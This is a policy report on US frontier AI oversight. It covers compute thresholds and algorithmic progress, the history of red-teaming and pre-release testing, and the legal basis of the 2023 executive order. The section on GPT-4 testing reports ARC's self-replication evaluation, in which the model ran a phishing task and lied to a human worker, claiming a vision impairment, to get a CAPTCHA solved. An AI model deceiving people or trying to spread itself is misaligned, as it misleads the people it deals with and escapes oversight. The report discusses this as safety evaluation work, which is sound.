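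Early warning is also useful only if someone can act on it. A software company can use the best model to find and fix security flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that this may not work in biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one. The head start can also disappear. If the leaders reach a performance ceiling, as programs for reading handwritten digits did in the early 2000s at above 99% accuracy, everyone else catches up. If a leader publishes its model's weights, others don't have to train the model themselves. Pilz and colleagues concluded that overseeing the largest developers would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

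### A first filter that misses things

Another reply is that a compute threshold is only a first filter, so it doesn't matter much that it is crude. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute should determine which models get a closer look, and tests of the models should help determine what their developers have to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives much the same advice.

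This argument is convincing when the filter catches a harmless model. If a model trained with more than 10^26 operations turns out to be safe, its developer has only lost some time on paperwork and tests. But better algorithms let dangerous models pass under the threshold, and no later test corrects that error because nobody examines those models again.

The filter reply therefore works only if regulators have a second way to catch models below the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can classify such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The interim conditions in section 4.2 had no equivalent for general-purpose models. The order defined the models of concern by their dangerous abilities, but until the Commerce Department wrote new conditions, a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was exempt from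 reporting however capable it was.

### Moving the number

Officials can also change the number, as section 4.2(b) required them to do regularly, but it is hard to decide which way to move it. They would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved to keep covering the same ability, or raise it as training runs grew to keep covering only the most advanced models. Export officials had faced a simpler problem, since faster hardware gave them reason to keep raising their limits.

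Lowering the threshold brings in universities and small companies, for whom the paperwork is a bigger burden, and gives officials more reports to read. It also brings in old models. A threshold of 6 × 10^24 might be right for models trained with the methods of 2026, but it would also cover models trained with that much computation in 2023, which were weaker. Officials could exempt models trained before a certain date, but that would make the rule more complicated.

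In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They were worried about the workload, since their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 operations, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to about 2,000. Heim, who co-wrote the study, has thus consistently treated thresholds as a way to find the most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of danger. That position is coherent, but it leaves other rules to deal with dangerous abilities once models need little compute to have them.

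Officials could instead replace training compute with "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency. A model trained with 10^25 operations using algorithms ten times more efficient than some baseline would count as 10^26. This would stop better algorithms from weakening the threshold, but it would also remove most of the reasons for choosing compute. Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation for now. Regulators would have to agree on a baseline and a performance test, developers could not know the result before training, and the figures might reveal trade secrets.

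### Hooker's critique of 2024

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others a year earlier. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast for a fixed number, that better data and training methods could substitute for compute, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26.

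Much of her evidence was about small models overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the model with fewer parameters may have used more training compute, as with Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-3. The studies of AlexNet's successors support her conclusion better because they held performance constant and counted operations.

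Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable. But the threshold would rise with the frontier, so models that reached the same abilities with less compute would still fall below it, unless the index covered them. Erben and colleagues add that developers find it hard to plan around a threshold that moves with other companies' training runs, and that the leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

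Another critique, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, argues that thresholds speed up their own decline by giving developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. Section 4.2 probably had little such effect, because a run of 10^26 operations costs so much that developers already had a strong reason to use less, and the order required only reports. A licensing requirement that could stop a project would give them a stronger incentive.

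### What later evidence added

The rate for language models turned out to be close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for images. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) followed up their work with data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds it to threefold and warns that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

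Small developers may gain less than this average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the other was the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind demonstrated with Chinchilla. Both help more in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress came from growing budgets rather than the passage of time. If this is right, abilities spread to small developers more slowly than the table above implies, and a threshold would weaken more slowly too. But the estimate extrapolates from smaller experiments, and if two changes account for most of six years' progress, the next large change could come suddenly.

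The price of using a model with a given capability has fallen much faster than the computation needed to train one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the fall in price at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. This is poor evidence against a training threshold, because prices also reflect cheaper hardware, competition, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than would otherwise make sense, so that it can replace a larger, more expensive one. By one estimate, ten to 100 times more training compute makes each answer about ten times cheaper to produce. In that case the price falls because training compute has risen, which makes the model more likely to exceed the threshold.

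A more serious change is that developers now use more of their compute after pretraining. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They predicted that these improvements would not let models skip several generations, and pointed out that the largest models benefit from them too. A year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pretraining, whereas fine-tuning had typically used 1%. A rule can account for this by counting the compute used in all training, as the EU's does.

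Counting all training compute still leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several methods that use more compute at this stage, including "best-of-n" sampling, in which the model makes many attempts and a checker picks the best. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the checker can recognise a correct solution, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts will be correct is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The model's training compute is the same whether it makes one attempt or 50. This too favours the leaders, since a large company can pay for more attempts than a small one, but it makes training compute alone a worse guide to what a model can do than it was in 2020.

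### What the drafters did about it

Section 4.2 made the thresholds interim and required regular updates, but it did not mention algorithms. The update requirement also covered computing clusters, and faster hardware alone would have justified it, so it doesn't prove that the drafters had the efficiency studies in mind. The section also didn't specify whether the Secretary of Commerce should set the thresholds to track frontier models or a fixed level of danger. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every nine months, then by September 2024, when the department proposed to keep the figure at 10^26, developers could have matched a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 with about 4 × 10^25.

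The European legislators were more explicit. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler note that citing hardware efficiency is confused if it refers to cheaper chips, which let more companies afford 10^25 operations but don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

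Some people close to the debate knew of the problem. Markus Anderljung co-wrote the 2020 paper on data efficiency, the 2022 proposal for compute tiers in public research computing, and *Frontier AI Regulation*. The tiers in the 2022 proposal would have moved with the frontier automatically, whereas the executive order relied on officials to update its threshold.

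## Where did the idea of outside testing before release come from?

A compute threshold identifies models that might be dangerous, but someone then has to test them. The idea that people outside the company should do this before release came from fairness audits of AI products, red-teaming in computer security, and OpenAI's decisions about how to release its own models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 50 outsiders had looked for faults in it at the company's invitation. The executive order that October required companies to report the results of such tests, but it didn't require them to use outside testers.

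### Audits of finished products

Early audits of AI dealt mostly with fairness and examined products already in use. In one, outside researchers ran photographs through commercial face-analysis programs and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Researchers often did not need the companies' permission for this work, because anyone could use the products.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside audits usually came after a system had already harmed people. They also noted that auditors saw only the system's outputs, because companies kept the training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets.

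All but one of these researchers worked at Google, and they proposed moving the audit inside the company and doing it before launch. A dedicated team of employees would check a product against the company's own principles throughout its development, and the team's findings could lead the company to abandon the product. The researchers borrowed some of their methods from aerospace and medicine, where engineers list the ways a design could fail, and the effects of each failure, before anyone uses it.

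Employees have obvious reasons not to criticise their employer, however. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, gave the example of Google dismissing AI researchers and blocking their criticism of large language models. Two researchers who left Google in that dispute, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written the 2020 proposal for internal audits. (Google said that Gebru had resigned.)

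The 2022 paper distinguishes audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer examines it or hires someone to do so, as when a supermarket inspects a supplier's farm. In a third-party audit, a nominally independent body examines it. But Raji and colleagues warned that some people would not call an auditor external if the company paid for the audit. They also compared audits in finance, health and environmental protection, and found that auditors in all these fields had some way to see confidential information, while auditors of AI usually did not.

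Independent tests can still miss serious flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested companies' facial recognition programs for years without measuring how the results differed between demographic groups, so it missed that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The 2023 order directed the same agency to write guidance on red-teaming.

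### Red teams

An auditor compares a product with a standard, which is difficult when the product is a general-purpose model and nobody has written down everything it should and shouldn't do. Red teaming, a method from computer security, doesn't need a complete standard. A red team tries to break into an organisation's systems as an attacker would, so that the organisation can fix the weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. Many companies also pay "bug bounties" to strangers who report flaws.

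*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) suggested using both methods for AI. It defines a red-team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system, and recommends that AI developers run such exercises, share what they learn, and try offering bounties for evidence of bias or unsafe behaviour.

Either outsiders or a developer's own staff can do red-teaming. Brundage and colleagues thought that people who had not built a system might find it easier to think like an attacker, but they also considered in-house teams valuable because AI systems differ so much from one another. A law that requires red-teaming therefore leaves open who should do it.

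### GPT-2's outside partners

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. It released a version about a twelfth of the size straight away, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. This *staged release* was meant to give OpenAI time to study the effects of each version before publishing the next.

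Four outside groups studied GPT-2 during this period. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily its text could mislead people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies considered how terrorists and extremists might use it. A group at the University of Oregon studied its biases, and one at the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect its text statistically. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that partners received a copy of the model, a secure connection for generating text with it, or both. The Texas group's project involved fine-tuning the model, which auditors of commercial products could rarely do.

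OpenAI's agreement for sharing GPT-2 with research partners gave OpenAI most of the power. A partner had to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The partner accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited". OpenAI's summary of the agreement included no right for a partner to delay the model's release. A researcher who concluded that the full model was too dangerous could tell OpenAI, but would have needed its approval to publish the evidence.

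OpenAI's partners at Cornell found that larger versions of the model brought diminishing returns in fooling human readers. Solaiman and colleagues write that the partnerships helped give OpenAI the confidence to release the full model. They had also found little evidence of misuse, but nobody could tell whether the caution had worked or had been unnecessary, because there was no comparable release without it.

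A staged release also works only while the developer controls the model. Two students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had released its own in full, and OpenAI accepted that it could no longer rely on secrecy. Solaiman's later survey, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), gives another example. In 2022 Stability AI let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's own computers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

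### Who should choose the testers?

Sam Altman had suggested in 2015 that third parties review parts of the code of very advanced AI, without specifying who they would be. Brundage and colleagues went into more detail in 2020. Independent auditors would get secure access to information that a developer could not publish, and would check whether its claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were true. They described four possible arrangements:

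- an independent body that the government backs with powers to police and punish;
- auditing entirely within government, by several agencies;
- auditing by one or more private expert organisations;
- internal auditing, after which the company publishes some or all of the results.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommends a task force to study how to audit AI systems and how to fund the audits, because nobody had yet established a method and somebody would have to pay. It also says that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it. A follow-up paper, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), adds that auditors could confirm a company's claims, or publish anonymous summaries, without revealing users' private data.

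None of this prevents a developer from inviting only friendly testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", recommends auditing models during a staged release and letting a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets early access. If the developer decided, testers might fear losing their access for publishing unflattering results. The recommendation was the closest anyone had come to a detailed proposal for outside testing before full release, but it didn't specify what the tests should cover or what should happen if a model did badly.

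### DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

OpenAI kept control over who tested its models. It gave selected companies commercial access to GPT-3 while scholars were still finding biases in it, including a tendency to associate Muslims with violence. When a journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, about this in 2021, she said that testing and release had so far happened in parallel and that "maybe that should change for future models".

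In February 2022, before releasing DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to find as many flaws as they could, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. OpenAI agreed, and at first admitted about 400 people, for non-commercial use. By 18 May it was ready to add up to 1,000 people a week, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The testers had influenced how OpenAI released the model, but their advice did not bind the company. Brundage, by then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues had been keen to release it because competitors were catching up.

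For GPT-4, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month the model finished training and seven months before its release. The more than 50 experts came from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They worked with early versions of the model, some with few safeguards and others with safeguards still in development. OpenAI's account of the testing, in the system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), includes these findings:

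- On weapons, GPT-4 shortened the time that testers needed to research their questions, in some cases by several hours, but its answers were often vague or wrong. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.
- On cybersecurity, it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.
- On propaganda, it could rival human writers in many areas, especially with a human editor.

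OpenAI acknowledged that most of the testers it chose had university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected what they looked for. It also wrote that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. It couldn't have been, because a small group of testers is likely to miss rare faults. Suppose 50 testers each try 200 prompts, and a fault appears at random in one of every 20,000. The chance that they see it at least once in their 10,000 prompts is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 39%. Ten million prompts from the public would produce the fault about 500 times. Experts do better because they look where they expect trouble, but that doesn't help much with faults nobody expects.

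The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money and set up further copies. The tasks included running a phishing attack and installing another language model on a new server. In one task, the model contacted a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be a person with a vision impairment.

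ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources. But it could not fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning might have brought out abilities that ordinary prompts did not. In this respect it had less access than the Texas researchers had to GPT-2. It also did not test the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts, both of which mattered for these tasks. The system card states that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk from the model OpenAI released.

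The testing of GPT-4 had both features that a detailed precedent for this part of the policy would need: testers from outside the developer and access before release. But it was a private arrangement, and OpenAI set all the terms. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ARC or any other tester could have stopped the release.

### From invitation to reporting duty

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which turned this practice into general advice. They recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or acquiring weapons, and separately for a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. They said developers should use the results to decide whether to continue training and whether to release a model, and should give outside researchers and auditors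 access to run their own tests. The co-authors included Christiano and Jack Clark, who had worked on the release of GPT-2. The same month, senators heard proposals for licences that would depend on tests.

On 21 July 2023 the White House got Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make voluntary commitments that included testing their most capable new models before release, partly through independent experts. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The commitments applied only to models more capable than the best then available, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

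The order of 30 October made part of this compulsory. It required companies to report red-team results, mostly on subjects that also appear in the July commitments. Self-replication is the most telling of these subjects because it was a specialised concern of AI safety researchers, and ARC had tested GPT-4 for it only months earlier.

The order's definition of red-teaming also seems to be borrowed. The Federal Register text defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually done by dedicated "red teams". This is very close to the 2020 definition by Brundage and colleagues, which OpenAI had quoted in GPT-4's system card. The order cites no source, so the drafters could have found the wording in either document or taken it from someone who knew them. But two definitions are unlikely to match this closely by chance, and the match is stronger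 evidence of borrowing than exists for the order's compute thresholds.

The executive order slightly changed the meaning of "red-teaming". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that security professionals usually use the term for imitating an attack, whereas the order's definition covers any structured search for flaws, including discriminatory outputs. OpenAI had already become uneasy about the term. GPT-4's system card explains in a footnote that the company was looking for clearer terminology, partly to avoid giving people false assurance.

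The order did not repeat the promise to use independent experts. Its definition mentions testing "in collaboration with developers of AI", but section 4.2 did not require testers from outside the company. A different section required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, and to consult "third-party evaluators" as appropriate. The reporting duty was therefore closest to the last of the four arrangements from 2020, internal auditing followed by disclosure, except that the company disclosed the results to the government rather than the public.

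The White House presented the duty as stronger than it was. In a fact sheet quoted by The CyberWire, it said the measures would ensure AI systems were safe "before companies make them public". But section 4.2 did not make release depend on the results, so a company could report that its model had done badly and still release it.

This was still a real change from the July commitments, which companies could break without penalty. A company whose tests produced worrying results could no longer legally keep them to itself.

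### Government testers and hired auditors in 2026

The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since returned to outside testing but has made it voluntary.

| Policy | Who tests or audits | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The company and independent experts | Nothing |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Anyone the company chooses, including its own staff | Reporting the results to the government |
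| Executive order, June 2026 | Government agencies, if the company agrees | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An internal team and an auditor hired by the company | Nothing |

Officials changed their minds because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model's release because it could find and exploit security flaws in software, which alarmed people in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump still hesitated, postponing a ceremony in May because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. He signed the order on 2 June.

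Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. Developers can then submit these models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call (2026). Developers and agencies select the partners together, and the partners also get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

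The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described this as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That description overlooks a voluntary programme the Commerce Department was already running. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) mentions the programme and also notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. Because the NSA now administers the classified benchmarks, the government has testers whose expertise in cyberattacks few private auditors could match. The agency has less to offer on bias or other harms that the fairness auditors studied.

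The accord of 29 September brought in private auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering making the commitments binding.

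The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

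The accord thus calls for an outside auditor, which the 2023 order did not, but drops the order's legal duty to report. It also has the weakness that Raji and colleagues identified in 2022, because each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The December timetable includes nothing like the neutral board that the Stanford report proposed.

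## Which existing legal powers did the executive order reuse?

Section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order drew on two existing laws. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from American companies, and President Biden used it to get reports on AI models and large computing clusters. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and Biden used it as the basis for new rules on cloud companies' foreign customers. Together, the laws let officials find out who was training the largest models but gave them no general power to stop the training.

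### Section 705

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could make private companies supply what the armed forces needed. Three parts of it remain in force. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, Title III lets the government pay for new production capacity, and Title VII contains other powers, including section 705.

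The act serves "national defense", and *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, traces how Congress has widened that term. In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, preparation for disasters and other emergencies in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banking networks, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

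Under section 705, the president can require reports and records from any person, and inspect their books and premises, "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the act. It also lets him collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence. He can do all this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so officials can send out a questionnaire without first making a regulation. They usually have to keep the answers confidential, and the maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

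The executive order invoked the Defense Production Act without naming a section. Within days, the law firm Covington identified section 705 as the most relevant provision. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, reached the same conclusion from the order's wording and the Commerce Department's later statements.

Commerce already held this power when President Biden told it to demand reports from AI companies, because President Obama had delegated the power to it in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, mostly uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. It sends companies questions, writes an assessment and moves on to another industry. In February 2022, for example, it finished a study of supply chains for information and communications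 technology. In November 2026, Newsroom America published an announcement that the bureau and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers about what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry.

The bureau assessed the American AI industry in 1994. That survey is a precedent for using this law to question AI companies, though there is no evidence that the drafters of the 2023 order had it in mind.

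### An open-ended duty

An ordinary industrial survey collects information once. If the bureau had surveyed AI developers only in January 2024, it would have missed a developer's decision that March to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Section 4.2 avoided this problem by requiring companies to report "on an ongoing basis", with no end date. It also selected companies by the kind of model they were developing or intended to develop, while a survey normally covers a whole industry or supply chain.

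The institute's memorandum calls this use of section 705 aggressive and unusual by historical standards. It notes that President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary surveys. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, he said that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned and worked in businesses. His statement had no legal force, and the surveys continued.

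Section 705 gave the drafters the power to ask for information, but they had to decide what to ask for, because the statute has no computation threshold and no list of dangerous abilities. They were not the first to connect the statute with AI, since a memo proposing licences had named it in the spring of 2023. Still, the documents tie the order's legal power to an earlier source more firmly than they do its metric or its number, because the order invokes the act by name.

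### Know your cloud customer

The order's cloud provisions were based on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents use the law mainly for sanctions, and it was the only or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies they had declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

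The cloud rules grew out of one of those emergencies in four steps:

1. In April 2015, President Obama's Executive Order 13694 declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad.
2. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984. It told Commerce to write a know-your-customer rule, which would make American cloud companies check the identity of foreigners who rented their computers. Commerce published an advance notice, an early request for comments, and then took no further formal steps for more than two years.
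3. In October 2023, President Biden's order revived the plan and added AI. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked identities too.
4. On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to put this into effect. Each cloud company would need a "Customer Identification Program" for verifying foreign customers and keeping records about them.

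The order therefore added AI to an existing plan for catching hackers. Its cloud provisions covered models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity" and did not mention biological weapons. They had a narrower aim than the rest of section 4.2, probably because the emergency they relied on was about cyberattacks.

Covington attributed the cloud rules to the Defense Production Act. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* attributes them to the emergency powers law, which is more convincing because the rules applied only to foreign customers and built on the 2021 order. The memorandum adds that the rules were much less controversial than the reports on models.

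### A version for all large customers

In the same month as the order, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a broader scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It would apply to anyone, American or foreign, who wanted enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would have to identify each customer and its owners, ask what the computing power was for, keep records, and report customers who matched a government description of high risk. The government could also tell providers to refuse some of these customers.

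Egan and Heim wanted to define the threshold by total operations, starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, and to review it regularly. Cloud companies could apply it without looking at a customer's code or data, because they already bill by the chip-hour. An A100 running at 30% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^17 operations an hour, so a customer would need roughly 300 million chip-hours to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

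The idea came from banking, where its record is mixed. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks also had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a trick known as structuring.

AI developers could do something similar by training a model at one provider for a month, saving the weights and continuing at another. If a company split a run of 10^26 operations equally among ten providers, each would see only 10^25. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch this, but noted that antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors. Providers would also find it hard to check what a customer was doing, since running a popular model can take as much computing as training one,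 and some cloud services hide the customer's data even from the provider.

This proposal was detailed, but it appeared too late to be a likely source for the order. But Egan and Heim point out that Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer checks on AI computing. The order's cloud rules could not have gone as far as the proposal, because the emergency powers law covers dealings with foreigners. Checks on American customers would have needed another legal basis.

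### Was the reporting requirement lawful?

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups argued that President Biden had misused the Defense Production Act. They said that the act was about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls both arguments legally dubious.

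The memorandum is right that section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not require the president to declare an emergency. The act's statement of policy covers "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Only the cloud rules depended on a declared emergency, and one was in effect.

The argument about production is harder to dismiss. Mehra, who made the fullest case for it, accepts that section 705 is broadly worded. But the information has to help the president carry out the act, and she reads the act as a way to ensure the country has the goods it needs for defence. Earlier presidents had used it to speed up an oil pipeline in Alaska, rare earth mining and ventilator production, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra suspects that officials mostly wanted the reports so they could write regulations later, which is not one of the act's purposes. She cites a case in which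 a federal appeals court required a clear connection between a president's order and the aims of the statute behind it.

The government has two replies under Section 705. The section separately permits studies of whether industry can support national defence, and the armed forces want advanced AI. National defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, "whether physical or cyber-based", so officials have a reason to ask whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. These replies justify some of the required reports better than others. A company's training plans and the security of its weights are close to what an industrial survey might cover, but the results of a self-replication test are not.

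Mehra also complains that the order imposed costly duties because of vague worries about bias, fraud and lost jobs. This is unfair to section 4.2, which covered models with dangerous abilities, such as helping people make weapons. The phrases she quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, which introduce a long document on many subjects.

Mehra's other main argument is that the president bypassed Congress. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress said so clearly. Mehra had no figures for the cost of the reports. Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and writing a report costs little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations, so the economic significance looks small. Her case on political significance is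 stronger, because members of Congress had introduced more than 120 AI bills and passed only a handful, mostly to promote research.

But Mehra did not think compulsory reports were always unlawful. She expected courts to accept an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities as a guard against foreign adversaries. So she and the institute disagree mostly about how closely the reports must relate to defence, and less about whether section 705 can apply to AI at all. The institute conceded that the order's use of section 705 in peacetime raised potentially troubling questions about executive overreach.

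Nobody had sued by the time the institute wrote, and the order did not last long enough for a court to settle the matter. A single survey would probably have been easier to defend than permanent reporting, because the department had conducted surveys for decades.

### Why the institute thought licensing needed a new law

Section 705 could not support a licence, because a company that has answered the government's questions is free to carry on. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* looked for other powers that might fill the gap and deliberately included far-fetched ones. It still concluded that existing law was not enough for a full system of tracking and licensing. Several laws could have supported part of one:

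| Legal power | How it might have worked | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Title I of the Defense Production Act | Officials allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions | The government has not allocated goods under the act since the Cold War |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An American developer needs a safety evaluation before selling access to a model abroad | Purely domestic business is outside the law, and an exemption for "informational materials" might cover model weights |
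| Export controls | A developer needs a licence to publish a model's weights | Published software is generally exempt, and the rule might violate the constitutional right to free speech |
| Conditions on federal money | Contractors must have large models certified before release | A company can turn down the money |
| Atomic Energy Act | A developer needs a permit for a model that could work out secret nuclear weapons data | The same free-speech problem, and no precedent for applying the law to AI |

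Title I appears to give the government the most power. If a company failed to meet officials' conditions, they could in theory order it to prioritize other work, which would delay its next model. But during the Covid pandemic, the government used Title I to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients. Using it to hold back an industry would have been unprecedented, and the institute thought it unlikely.

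In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, on free-speech grounds. The institute thought the government might have a stronger case for restricting model weights, because people cannot read them and they only instruct a computer. That question remained open, so a licence based on export law could have spent years in court.

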